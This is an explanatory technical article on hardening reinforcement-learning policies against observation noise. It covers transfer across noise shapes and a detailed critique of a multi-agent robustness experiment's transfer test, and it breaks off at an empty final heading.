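# Does a policy hardened against one kind of observation noise withstand other kinds?

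## What does it mean to harden a policy against observation noise?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and a number called the reward scores the result. The basic theory assumes that the agent knows its true situation, but real agents rely on sensors, which make errors. Observation noise is any corruption of the information reaching the agent that doesn't alter the environment itself. Hardening is training meant to keep the agent's performance up under a chosen kind of observation noise. After training, the agent may encounter a different kind, and the protection may or may not carry over.

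Take a small cart that drives itself down a long corridor. Its state s is its distance from the centre line in metres, counted positive to the right, and it has 0.25 m of clearance on each side. At every time step the cart takes an action a, a sideways correction, and earns a reward of 1. Touching a wall ends the trip. The policy π is the rule that leads from state to action. In general it gives a probability π(a|s) to each action; the cart's rule is simpler, and moves it back towards the centre by a tenth of the indicated distance. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

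J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cart that never touches a wall collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A faulty position sensor reports ŝ when the cart is at s, and the policy acts on ŝ. If the cart is 0.1 m right of centre and the sensor reads 0.2 m left of centre, the policy steers the cart further right from its true position.

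### The state-adversarial model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation the form that most later work uses. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor. Their state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) for every true state s, which contains the observations that may stand in for s, and an adversary ν, a rule that picks one of them. A single step runs as follows:

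1. The environment is in its true state sₜ.
2. The adversary picks a corrupted observation ŝₜ = ν(sₜ) from B(sₜ).
3. The agent draws its action aₜ from π(·|ŝₜ).
4. The environment moves to sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

The last step uses sₜ, so the corruption can do harm only by changing the action. B(s) is usually the set of all observations that differ from s by at most ε in each coordinate, where ε is the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 of the brightness range for Atari games. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they normalised the state and set ε to 0.075.

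The worst-case return of a policy is its return under the adversary that lowers it most. For the cart with ε = 0.3 m, one very damaging adversary always reports a position 0.3 m too far left. The cart corrects to the right, using up its 0.25 m of clearance and hitting the wall before the reading reaches zero.

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an older model in which an agent receives observations with known probabilities given the state. A POMDP fixes those probabilities in advance, whereas here they depend on what the adversary does, as Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, proved that the agent faces an ordinary POMDP once the adversary's strategy is fixed. Memory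 helps in a POMDP, and they illustrate this with a grid that has one target and several traps. An adversary that shifts the observed position by a single cell repeatedly drives a policy that would be perfect on clean observations into a trap. A policy that remembers past observations, computed against that same adversary, earns close to the full reward.

Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that in some state-adversarial problems no policy, even one with full memory, is the best worst-case choice from every starting state. So "hardened" should mean that a policy's return holds up under an explicitly stated noise format, because optimality against everything the budget allows may be unattainable.

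### The four parts of a noise format

A noise format is the rule that turns a true state into a corrupted observation. For noise that adds an error to the state, one can write it as

ŝₜ = sₜ + mₜ + c·zₜ,

where zₜ is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The distribution of zₜ is the shape of the noise, the number c is its scale, and mₜ is its centre. The fourth part is dependence over time: how the errors at one step relate to those before it.

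Three shapes recur in this literature. For an error x with centre m, their densities are:

- Gaussian with standard deviation σ: (1/(σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − m)²/(2σ²)).
- Laplace with scale b: (1/(2b)) · exp(−|x − m|/b).
- Uniform with half-width w: 1/(2w) between m − w and m + w, and zero elsewhere.

The parameters σ, b and w measure different things, though each is sometimes called "scale" or "size".

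| Noise | Variance | Standard deviation if the parameter is 1 | Parameter that gives a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (σ) | σ² | 1 | σ = 1 |
| Laplace (b) | 2b² | 1.41 | b = 0.71 |
| Uniform (w) | w²/3 | 0.58 | w = 1.73 |

Laplace noise with scale 1 therefore has twice the variance of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. If a policy does worse when Laplace noise replaces Gaussian noise with the same parameter, either the different shape or the larger variance could be the reason. For the cart, a parameter of 0.3 m gives a standard deviation of 0.30 m under Gaussian noise, 0.42 m under Laplace and 0.17 m under uniform. With matched variances, the noise distributions differ only in shape, including how often very large errors occur.

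Gaussian and Laplace errors also have no upper limit, so neither stays within a budget ε unless its tails are cut off. Uniform noise with w = ε fits the budget exactly.

The centre of the noise, m, deserves more attention than it tends to get, because an adversary usually acts through it. It may be fixed at zero, or an adversary may choose it at each step after inspecting the true state. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses noise formats of both kinds in its experiment, including a Gaussian whose mean is set by a trained adversary. The deterministic adversary of the state-adversarial model adds no random part, so the corruption consists entirely of the centre.

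Under independent uniform errors of up to 0.3 m either way, the cart's policy of correcting a tenth of the indicated distance averages out most of the error, and the cart stays near the centre line with a standard deviation of roughly 4 cm. Under the adversary that always shifts the reading by 0.3 m, which is within the same limit, the cart hits the wall. Zhang and colleagues measured the same contrast in their 2021 paper on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, using an unhardened policy and a noise budget of 0.15. The policy's average return was 5687 on clean observations, 5261 under uniform random noise and −872 under a learned adversary. Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks as tricking the robot into moving away from its goal.

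Errors that depend on one another over time can do similar damage without an adversary. Suppose the sensor draws one uniform error at the start of the trip and keeps it. At any single step, the error has the same shape, scale and centre as before. But the errors no longer average out over the trip, so the cart settles off-centre by the full error. In a long enough corridor, it hits a wall on one trip in six, whenever the draw exceeds 0.25 m. The deterministic adversary behaves a little like this, since it returns the same error whenever the agent returns to the same state. Kaplowitz and colleagues list corruptions that are tied to one another from step to step as temporally coupled perturbations, and work on these treats the dependence explicitly.

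### Three ways to harden a policy

The simplest method is to add random noise in training. At each step the trainer draws an error from a fixed distribution and adds it to the observation, and the policy is trained with an ordinary learning algorithm. The objective is the average return under that noise, with no search for a worst case. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) trains some of its comparison policies this way, with errors from a normal distribution truncated at fixed bounds. The method needs no second network and no knowledge of the policy's weak points. What the agent learns depends on the regularities in the noise. A cart trained on independent errors can do well by making small corrections and letting the errors cancel, but this doesn't help if a sensor is always off by 0.3 m.

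A trainer can instead penalise changes of action under small corruptions. This method rests on a proof by Zhang and colleagues (2020) that the return a policy loses to the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed corruption can make in its action probabilities. The measure of change is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, report that the original constant was wrong. They correct it to 2·max|R|/(1 − γ)² and average the change over the states that the policy visits. The bound is loose, so it works better as a reason for the penalty than as a guarantee. For the cart, with rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000, while the most the cart can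 lose is 100, so the bound is informative only if the average change in action probabilities is below 0.005.

The trainer searches around each visited state for the corrupted observation that would move the action furthest, and adds the size of that movement to the quantity that training minimises. Plain gradient ascent can't start from the uncorrupted state because the gradient of the movement is zero there, so Zhang and colleagues either add randomness to the search or compute an upper limit on how far the network's output can move. The penalty also makes the policy less responsive to its observations. In the limit, it produces a cart that ignores its sensor, so sensor errors can't harm it, but it drifts into the wall when the floor slopes. In the 2021 paper, a penalty weight of 1.0 on Hopper gave a return of 1436 on clean observations, compared with 3705 for the penalised policy in the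 main comparison. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) pursue the same aim by designing the network to limit how fast its action scores can change with the observation.

Training against a learned adversary adds a second policy that chooses the corruptions. While the agent is frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is the negative of the agent's, so any standard algorithm can train it. Zhang and colleagues built their 2021 method on this fact. They alternate between training the adversary and training the agent, freezing one while the other improves. The adversary proposes an error, and the program clips it to the budget. Because the agent faces a POMDP while the adversary is frozen, they also gave it memory by using a recurrent network.

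Earlier attempts used weaker attacks computed from the agent's own value estimates, and they worked poorly. In the 2020 experiments, a Hopper policy attacked on half of its training steps had a return of 174 on clean observations, compared with 3168 for an unhardened policy. The learned adversary did much better, but it needs extra trajectories, so Andam and colleagues prefer penalties. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the most widely studied defences.

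Training can also combine the penalty with the learned adversary. The 2021 paper reports each policy's lowest return on Ant across six kinds of attack. That return was 2511 with the penalty alone, 33 with the learned adversary and no memory, 716 with the adversary and memory, and 3765 with the adversary, memory and a penalty. Calling a policy "hardened" is therefore imprecise, because the method matters as well as the noise.

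### Transfer and the transfer gap

Write J(π, g) for the expected return of policy π when its observations pass through noise format g. Let H be a policy hardened under format f, and test it under a different format g. Transfer is the carrying-over of H's protection from f to g. To measure how much is missing, one needs a policy trained directly on g, the specialist S. The transfer gap is

transfer gap = J(S, g) − J(H, g).

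Both terms in the transfer gap use the test noise, and only the policy changes. In contrast, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines the robustness gap as a policy's value on clean observations minus the same policy's value under its worst adversary. A policy can have a large robustness gap and no transfer gap if the test noise destroys information that no training could recover.

People who say that hardening "transfers" may have any of three claims in mind. With U for an unhardened policy trained for the same task, they are:

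- H still works: J(H, g) is above some level that the task requires.
- H beats an unhardened policy: J(H, g) > J(U, g).
- H matches a specialist: the transfer gap is close to zero.

Suppose the cart must score at least 80 to be useful, and that under the test noise U scores 40, H scores 60 and S scores 90. Hardening has helped, but H is still unfit for the job and scores 30 points below S, which was trained on the test noise. Suppose instead that U scores 88, H scores 86 and S scores 89. Now H works and nearly matches S, but the noise is so mild that the unhardened policy works too and scores slightly higher than H, so the test provides no evidence that hardening helped.

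The specialist is a trained policy, not a theoretical optimum, so the gap can be negative if the specialist was trained badly. If the tester trains a new adversary against each policy, the formula compares H and S under different noise. Using one frozen adversary for both keeps the noise the same, but an adversary trained against one policy may miss the other's weak points. Either choice is defensible if the tester states it.

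## What happened when a hardened policy met Laplace, uniform and fixed Gaussian noise?

He and colleagues tested transfer in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They trained teams of agents under Gaussian observation noise that adversaries steered, then compared them with teams trained only on clean observations under four other noise formats, including uniform and Laplace noise. Across three tasks, the hardened team scored highest in ten of the twelve comparisons and came close to the comparison teams in the other two. He and colleagues conclude that their method is in general "robust to different types of state information attacks". The scores suggest that noisy training helped on these tasks, but it is much harder to tell which part of the training helped, or whether the shape of the noise mattered, because the formats differ from one another in several ways at once.

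### The training loop

Several agents act in one environment, each with its own observations, policy and reward. He et al. give each agent its own adversary, which sees the true state s and outputs a vector b. A perturbation function f turns s and b into the observation ŝ that the agent receives. The adversary's reward is again the negative of the agent's.

Their algorithm, robust multi-agent actor-critic (RMAAC), uses three neural networks for each agent. The actor is the agent's policy, and the adversary network chooses b. The critic estimates the discounted return that follows from a true state, given the choices of all the agents and adversaries. The agents need the critic only during training, so it can use information that they will lack later. Each time step of training runs as follows:

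1. Every adversary computes its b from the true state, and the program adds some random exploration noise to it.
2. The function f produces a corrupted observation for each agent.
3. Every actor picks an action from its corrupted observation, again with exploration noise.
4. The environment returns the rewards and the next true state, and the program stores the whole step in a memory that holds a million steps.
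5. For each agent, the program draws 1,024 stored steps and adjusts the critic. Its estimate for a step should match the reward at that step plus 0.95 times the estimate for the next one, which comes from slowly updated copies of the networks.
6. The program changes the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, and the adversary's weights in the direction that lowers it.

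In the last step, the adversary's weights ω change according to

ω ← ω − α · (∂ρ/∂ω) · [∂q/∂b + (∂q/∂a)(∂π/∂ŝ)(∂f/∂b)],

averaged over the drawn steps. Here ρ is the adversary's rule, π the actor, q the critic's estimate and α the learning rate. The term ∂q/∂b is the direct effect of b on the estimate. The product after it traces the harm through the agent: b changes the observation, the observation changes the action, and the action changes the return.

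RMAAC updates the agent and the adversary on the same batch, whereas Zhang and colleagues alternated between them. The adversary's learning rate is half the agent's. Training lasts 10,000 episodes of 25 steps, or 250,000 steps.

He and colleagues trained policies on two noise formats. In the linear format, the observation is s + b, where the adversary chooses the entire error b. In the Gaussian format, it is s + b + z, where z is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. The perturbation budget of ε = 0.5 limits b in both formats. The transfer test used the policies from the Gaussian format, which had already been trained on adversarial shifts of up to 0.5 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. This noise is large compared with the agents' starting positions, which the environments' standard code picks at random between −1 and 1 on each axis.

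### Tasks, baselines and the results before the transfer test

The tasks come from the multi-agent particle environments, a set of small two-dimensional worlds in which simple bodies move among landmarks. Three of them appear in the transfer test:

- In cooperative communication there are two agents and three coloured landmarks. Each agent has a target landmark that only the other agent knows, and the two share their reward, so they must learn to tell each other where to go.
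- In cooperative navigation three agents have to cover three landmarks. Their reward depends on how far the landmarks are from the agents, and collisions cost them.
- In predator-prey, slow predators chase fast prey around obstacles.

One baseline is MADDPG, published by Lowe and colleagues in 2017. Like RMAAC, it combines an actor for each agent with a critic that has access to all agents' information during training, but it has no adversary and no observation noise. The other is M3DDPG, from 2019, which uses a form of adversarial training to prepare each agent for unfavourable changes in the other agents' policies, but adds no noise to the agents' observations. In the experiments by He and colleagues, all three algorithms had the same network size, learning rate, batch size and number of episodes. RMAAC and MADDPG therefore differ mainly in the adversary and the noise, and comparing them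 can't separate the effects of the two.

In the main experiments, RMAAC had the highest mean reward in all five tasks under Gaussian noise and in four of five under linear noise. The exception was keep-away, where one agent tries to reach a landmark while an opponent pushes it off. Every team faced the adversaries that had trained alongside RMAAC's agents. These adversaries had learned the weak points of RMAAC's agents but not those of the baselines, so the setup probably favoured the baselines, which makes RMAAC's lead more impressive.

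On clean observations, RMAAC beat the baselines only in predator-prey. He et al. attribute this to a known trade-off in robust optimisation, where guarding against the worst case sacrifices some performance in ordinary conditions. They also tested all teams with standard Gaussian noise and no adversary. RMAAC led in cooperative communication, keep-away and predator-prey, and roughly matched the baselines in cooperative navigation. They do not claim a lead in the fifth task, physical deception, where two agents must keep an opponent from learning which landmark is the target.

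### Four new noise formats

For the transfer test, He and colleagues kept the policies fixed and ran 400 episodes of 25 steps under each noise format. RMAAC performed best under all four formats in cooperative communication and predator-prey, so the table gives only its result in cooperative navigation.

| Noise in the test | Who sets the centre | Variance about the centre | Did RMAAC lead in cooperative navigation? |
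|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint Gaussian | an adversary saved at a random point in training | 1 | yes |
| Uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 | nobody (centred on the true state) | 1/12 | no, but close |
| Fixed Gaussian | nobody (centred on the true state) | 1 | no, but close |
| Laplace with scale 1 | the fully trained adversary | 2 | yes |

Two of these formats closely resemble the training noise. The fixed Gaussian format is the training noise without the adversary, and it is also the standard Gaussian noise used in the main experiments. The result in cooperative navigation was the same both times, which is reassuring but isn't evidence about a new kind of noise. The checkpoint format also keeps the shape and scale of the training noise and changes only the adversary, which He and colleagues call non-optimal. They don't report which checkpoint they used. One from early in training might push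 the observations almost at random, while one from the last few hundred episodes might be nearly as harmful as the final version.

That leaves uniform and Laplace noise as the only formats with a different shape.

### Cooperative navigation and the centre of the noise

In cooperative navigation, RMAAC led under Gaussian noise when an adversary moved the centre, but not when the centre was fixed. The shape of the noise can't explain this split because both formats are Gaussian, and scale can't explain it because both have variance 1. RMAAC also led under Laplace noise, whose centre the adversary moves, but not under uniform noise, whose centre it doesn't move.

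Another experiment by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took the policies trained at variance 1 and tested them with Gaussian noise at seven variances from 0.001 to 3, with the fully trained adversary still choosing the centre of the noise. RMAAC led at every variance in all three tasks. At a variance of 0.001, the observation is almost exactly the true state plus the adversary's shift, while at 3 the random part is usually much larger than the shift. RMAAC kept its lead in cooperative navigation across this 3,000-fold range, but had no lead there under the fixed Gaussian format. It also led throughout a similar test of the policies trained on linear noise, with budgets from 0.01 to 2.

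A likely reason is that zero-centred errors tend to cancel, as they did for the cart in the corridor. If errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their average over a 25-step episode has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is less than a steady shift of 0.5. An agent that approaches a landmark in many small moves gets much of this cancellation without special training. If so, MADDPG's agents could already cope fairly well with unsteered noise in cooperative navigation, and hardening could improve them only a little.

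The reward variances that He and colleagues report fit this account. In cooperative navigation, the variance of MADDPG's rewards was 0.321 under standard Gaussian noise, compared with 0.376 on clean observations. In cooperative communication, the same noise raised it from 0.328 to 0.937, and raised M3DDPG's from 0.295 to 1.187. The variance for RMAAC's Gaussian-trained policies there rose only from 0.376 to 0.547. So random noise made the unhardened agents' rewards much more variable in cooperative communication, where RMAAC led, but not in cooperative navigation, where it didn't. A steady reward can still be low, so these figures are only weak evidence for the account.

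The benchmark study *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Gaussian observation noise as a baseline and describes it as simple and relatively easy to mitigate. This is one reason to be cautious about a good score under fixed Gaussian noise.

The split may also reflect overfitting to the training adversary. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues argue that existing methods often overfit to adversarial perturbations of observations. They train against a randomised adversary instead, and report that the resulting agents withstand diverse perturbations in StarCraft II and driving tasks. An overfitted policy would keep its lead only while it faced something like its old adversary, as happened in cooperative navigation. But RMAAC kept its lead in cooperative communication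 after the adversary was gone, so overfitting can't explain all of He and colleagues' results. Telling the two explanations apart in cooperative navigation would require a specialist trained on the fixed Gaussian noise. A large transfer gap would fit overfitting, while a gap near zero would mean that there was nothing to gain.

### Predator-prey and the clean baseline

RMAAC's four wins in predator-prey are weaker evidence for the hardening than its four in cooperative communication, because in predator-prey it also led on clean observations. Noise may have lowered every method's score by a similar amount, leaving RMAAC with the lead it already had. A lead that grew under noise would be better evidence, but He and colleagues give the mean rewards only as bar charts without printed values. The same problem affects their larger version of the task, with two prey, six predators and four landmarks,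 where RMAAC led on clean, randomly perturbed and adversarial observations.

A score in predator-prey also depends on how well the opposing side plays. Prey may escape often because they are skilful or because the predators are poor. He and colleagues say the charts show the reward of "the agents", which leaves unclear whose reward it is and how the opposing side trained.

Cooperative communication avoids both problems, because all its agents share one reward and RMAAC did not lead on clean observations. RMAAC still led under all four new noise formats, so this task gives the best evidence of the three that something learned under one kind of noise helped under others.

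### Shape and scale changed together

Even there, the result doesn't isolate shape. The parameter of the Laplace noise is 1, like that of the training noise, but its variance is 2. Consider how often a single coordinate lands more than 3 units from the centre:

- Under the Gaussian training noise this happens in 0.27% of draws.
- Under Laplace noise with the same variance, which has a scale parameter of 0.71, it would happen in 1.4%.
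- Under the Laplace noise that He and colleagues used, it happens in 5.0%.

An error of this size therefore occurs in a given coordinate about once per 25-step episode, instead of once in about fifteen episodes. Part of the increase comes from the Laplace distribution's heavier tails, and the rest from doubling the variance. RMAAC beat the baselines under the two changes combined, but this result doesn't show how a policy performs under heavy tails alone.

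For uniform noise, the mismatch is larger and in the opposite direction. Its standard deviation is 0.29, less than a third of the training noise's, so the test is much milder than anything the hardened policies trained on. He and colleagues' training curves show separate RMAAC policies, each trained with an adversary at a different Gaussian variance, and those trained at 0.5 or below all reached similar rewards. This suggests that a policy trained for noise with variance 1/12, the variance of the uniform noise, would probably lose very little reward to it. Doing well under this uniform noise is evidence that the policy tolerates weaker noise, and Gaussian noise of the same variance might well give the same ranking.

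All the set-ups use ε = 0.5, which makes the mismatch easy to miss. In the Gaussian and Laplace formats that use an adversary, ε limits only the adversary's shift b, and the random draw added to it has no limit. During training, a coordinate's total error exceeded 0.5 on roughly 62% to 66% of steps, depending on where the adversary had put the centre. In the uniform format, ε limits the total error.

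The paper's theory does not cover the Gaussian noise in this experiment. He and colleagues require the adversary to keep the corrupted observation within ε of the true state, and their proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that each choice of b leads to a different, definite observation. Gaussian draws satisfy neither condition, so any protection in the transfer test is an empirical finding about a trained network.

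### A contradiction about which formats use the adversary

The table of formats above follows the equations in the appendix, which conflict with He and colleagues' written description. They write that the checkpoint Gaussian and Laplace formats are independent of the trained adversaries' optimal policy, and then that the uniform and Laplace formats are not. This description puts Laplace noise in both groups and omits fixed Gaussian noise. By the equations, only the Laplace format uses the fully trained adversary. The checkpoint format uses an earlier one, and the uniform and fixed Gaussian formats use none.

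The sentence is probably a slip in the numbering of the formats, but it affects how to read the cooperative navigation result. If the Laplace noise in the actual runs was centred on the true state, RMAAC led there under a format that no adversary steered, and the results no longer divide cleanly between steered and unsteered noise. The comparison of the two Gaussian formats and the tests at seven variances would still support that division. He and colleagues posted the preprint on 30 July 2023, and its record lists no later version that might have corrected the sentence. Their code is public, so anyone can compare the implementation with the equations, though rerunning it requires older software, Python 3.5 and TensorFlow 1.8.

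### Adversarial training or ordinary practice with noise?

The hardened policies trained with random Gaussian noise for 250,000 steps, while the baselines trained without it. That alone might explain why RMAAC won under the fixed Gaussian format, even if the adversary contributed nothing. To settle this, one could train MADDPG with Gaussian noise of variance 1 on its observations and no adversary, then run the same four tests. If it matched RMAAC, the adversary would have been unnecessary for these kinds of noise. M3DDPG can't serve as this control because its adversarial training concerns the behaviour of other agents.

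He and colleagues' main experiments do contain something close to the opposite control. The policies they trained on linear noise faced an adversary but no Gaussian draw in their observations, apart from whatever randomness the exploration noise added to the adversary's output. He and colleagues tested these policies under standard Gaussian noise too. Their text discusses the mean rewards for "our method" as a whole, without separating the two kinds of training, but the printed reward variances are separate:

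| Trained on | Cooperative communication | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| Linear noise with an adversary | 0.592 | 4.629 |
| Gaussian noise with an adversary | 0.547 | 2.752 |
| Clean observations (MADDPG) | 0.937 | 2.900 |
| Clean observations (M3DDPG) | 1.187 | 3.644 |

In cooperative communication, the rewards of policies trained on linear noise varied almost as little as those of policies trained on Gaussian noise, and much less than those of either baseline. This suggests that the adversary itself helped reduce the variance there. In predator-prey, the policies trained on linear noise had the most variable rewards. Variances don't show which policies performed better, so the mean rewards would be far more useful.

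Some later work includes a control that the transfer test lacks, policies trained with plain noise. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has comparison policies trained with Gaussian noise on the observations of one randomly chosen agent per time step, and others trained against a gradient-based attack or a learned attacker, which allows a direct comparison between noise training and adversarial training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), like the transfer test, lacks this control. Its agents, trained with a combination of adversarial attacks and smoothing, succeeded more often than an unprotected baseline under Gaussian sensor noise and two gradient-based attacks, but this result doesn't show how much plain noise training would have achieved.

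### How large were the differences?

Because the means for the transfer test aren't printed, it is uncertain how large RMAAC's leads are and what "close" means in cooperative navigation. In their main charts, He and colleagues also added 100 to the rewards, most of which are negative, to make them easier to plot. This doesn't change the differences between bars, but it makes percentages calculated from the bars meaningless.

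The reward variances allow a rough estimate of how much the results over 400 test episodes could vary by chance. Assuming they are variances of single-step rewards, the difference between RMAAC's and MADDPG's mean episode rewards in cooperative navigation under standard Gaussian noise has a standard error of about 0.2 if successive steps are independent, and about 1.0 if rewards at all steps in an episode rise and fall together. In predator-prey the range is 0.6 to 3.0, so a lead of one or two points could easily be chance. For scale, RMAAC's mean episode rewards in a separate experiment were −210.41 in cooperative navigation and 6.12 in predator-prey.

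This estimate covers only chance variation in testing. Training results also vary by chance, since the same algorithm can produce better or worse policies from different random starts. In that separate experiment, He and colleagues averaged over ten runs, and the mean reward in cooperative communication had a standard deviation of about 1.7 across runs. For the transfer test, they describe a single trained team per task. The four results within a task therefore share that team's luck in training, and a team could lead under all four formats because its training happened to go well.

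## When does the shape of the noise matter, and when only its size?

He and colleagues changed the shape and the variance of the noise together, so their scores don't show how much each contributed. A calculation can isolate the effect of shape by holding the variance fixed. Whether shape matters depends mostly on how the agent's loss grows with the error. Shape has almost no effect if the loss grows smoothly and the errors are small, but it can determine most of the return if a single large error can end the episode.

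### Small errors and smooth losses

Let x be the error in one reading and L(x) the return that the agent loses because of it, with L(0) = 0. If L is smooth, it has a Taylor series

L(x) = L₁x + L₂x²/2 + L₃x³/6 + L₄x⁴/24 + …,

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the derivatives of L at zero error. Suppose that the noise is symmetric about zero with variance σ². Positive and negative errors then cancel in the odd terms, and the expected loss is

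E[L(x)] = L₂σ²/2 + κL₄σ⁴/24 + …

Here κ is the kurtosis, E[x⁴]/σ⁴, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare large errors. It is 1.8 for uniform noise, 3 for Gaussian and 6 for Laplace. The σ² term depends only on the variance. The shape of the noise first matters in the σ⁴ term, which is much smaller than the σ² term when σ is small.

Consider a robot that walks towards a distant beacon by compass. If the compass is off by x radians, the robot loses 1 − cos x of every metre it walks, so L₂ = 1 and L₄ = −1. The expected loss has an exact formula for each of the three shapes:

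| Standard deviation of the compass error | Loss under uniform noise | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radians (6°) | 0.499% | 0.499% | 0.498% |
| 0.3 radians (17°) | 4.44% | 4.40% | 4.31% |
| 1 radian (57°) | 43.0% | 39.3% | 33.3% |

At 6° the shape of the noise changes the loss by about a third of one per cent, which few experiments could detect. At 57° the shape matters a good deal, and Laplace noise does the least harm even though it has the heaviest tails. At equal variance, a distribution with more very large errors must also have more very small ones, and here a very large error increases the loss little more than a large one does, because the robot can't do worse than walk directly away from the beacon. Heavy tails do more harm only if the loss grows faster than the square of the error, which makes L₄ positive.

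The lost return depends on the errors in all of an episode's readings together, so the second-order part of the series includes products of errors from different steps. The averages of these products are the covariances between those steps. If the errors are independent, only the squares contribute on average, and a 25-step episode has 25 of them. If the sensor keeps one error throughout, all 625 products contribute. "Size" therefore has to mean the whole covariance, including dependence over time. That dependence is why a constant sensor error drove the cart into the wall when independent errors of the same variance did not. A shifted centre m is potentially worse still because, unless L₁ is zero, it adds a term L₁m that shrinks only linearly with m.

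Even in the fourth-order part, few terms depend on the noise's shape. With 25 independent errors, 25 terms contain the fourth power of a single error, which involves the kurtosis, and 300 terms multiply the squares of two different errors, which involves only their variances.

The transfer gap can be even smaller than the difference in returns. Suppose one policy is the best for Gaussian noise and another, the specialist, is the best for Laplace noise of equal variance. The two training objectives differ by an amount of order σ⁴, so the policies' parameters should differ by about as much. Near a smooth maximum, the loss in return grows with the square of the distance from the maximum, which makes the gap of order σ⁸. Halving σ would then cut the gap by a factor of 256. This assumes that each objective has a single, smooth maximum and that training finds it, so in practice poor training will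 often matter more than the shape of the noise.

Supervised learning has a well-known result of the same kind. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied networks that learn to predict targets from inputs with added noise. He expanded the squared prediction error as above and found that training with noise minimises

clean error + σ² × penalty.

The penalty contains the squared slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, plus a term that multiplies the curvature of the outputs by the prediction error. To this order in σ, the curvature term averages to zero at the minimum, leaving only the penalty on slopes. Bishop assumed that the noise is small, has mean zero and is uncorrelated between inputs, but he didn't need to specify its shape. Small uniform noise and small Gaussian noise of equal variance should therefore train nearly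 the same network.

This makes training with random noise similar to penalizing changes of action, as Zhang and colleagues did. The analogy isn't exact, because Bishop's training data are fixed while a reinforcement-learning agent's data depend on its own actions. The analogy also requires noise that is added to the input. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applies a second-order expansion to impulse noise, which wipes out random parts of the input, and finds a penalty on slopes that depends on the input's magnitude. A policy hardened with additive noise would have been trained under a different penalty from this one, even if the average variance were the same.

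### Where the expansion fails

Many agents choose from a short list of actions. Suppose the cart can only steer left or right, depending on the sign of its reading, and is a distance d from the switching point. Only an error larger than d in the wrong direction changes the action. Every derivative of L at zero error is therefore zero, and the expansion gives an expected loss of zero at every order. The true expected loss is the loss from the wrong action times the probability of such an error, which depends on the tail of the noise. A policy that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that change gradually with the reading, avoids this jump in loss.

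Kinks are a milder version of the same problem. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their response has a kink at zero. *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022) notes that the expansion needs corrections when noise carries a unit across such a kink, and questions whether it is valid for large noise even without a crossing. If the true state lies exactly at a kink and the loss is |x|, the expected loss is 0.87σ under uniform noise, 0.80σ under Gaussian and 0.71σ under Laplace. Unlike in the compass example, these differences stay the same in proportion however small the noise becomes.

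If the noise is large, the series can fail to converge even for a perfectly smooth loss. In the compass example with Laplace noise, this happens once σ exceeds 1.41 radians, and adding more terms then makes the estimate worse.

A less obvious failure occurs because small changes can grow over an episode. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained policies with three standard algorithms on simulated control tasks and measured the Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If λ is positive, a small initial difference grows roughly as e^(λt). On the walking and running tasks, λ was positive for all three algorithms. In one test, they changed the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The trajectories were clearly different after 50 steps, and the total reward also varied widely.

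They changed the true state once at the start and added no noise to the observations. But an observation error changes the action and therefore the next state, and that change can then grow in the same way. Young and Pugeault describe the return in these tasks as a fractal function of the starting state, jagged at every scale, so it has no derivatives to use in a Taylor series. They also cite a proof about small changes to a policy's parameters. It guarantees a bounded rate of change in the return only if λ < −ln γ, which is about 0.01 when γ = 0.99. If λ = 0.02, it guarantees only that the change in return is at most proportional to the square root of the parameter change, so a change 100 times smaller may still have a tenth of the effect.

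The expansion can't show whether shape matters for these walkers. Averaging over random noise smooths a jagged function, and if any tiny error scatters the trajectories over the same range of outcomes, neither the shape nor the size of small noise may make much difference. Not every trained policy is this sensitive to small errors. Two of the three algorithms gave negative exponents on the simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, meaning that trajectories converge again after a small disturbance.

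### A cliff at equal variance

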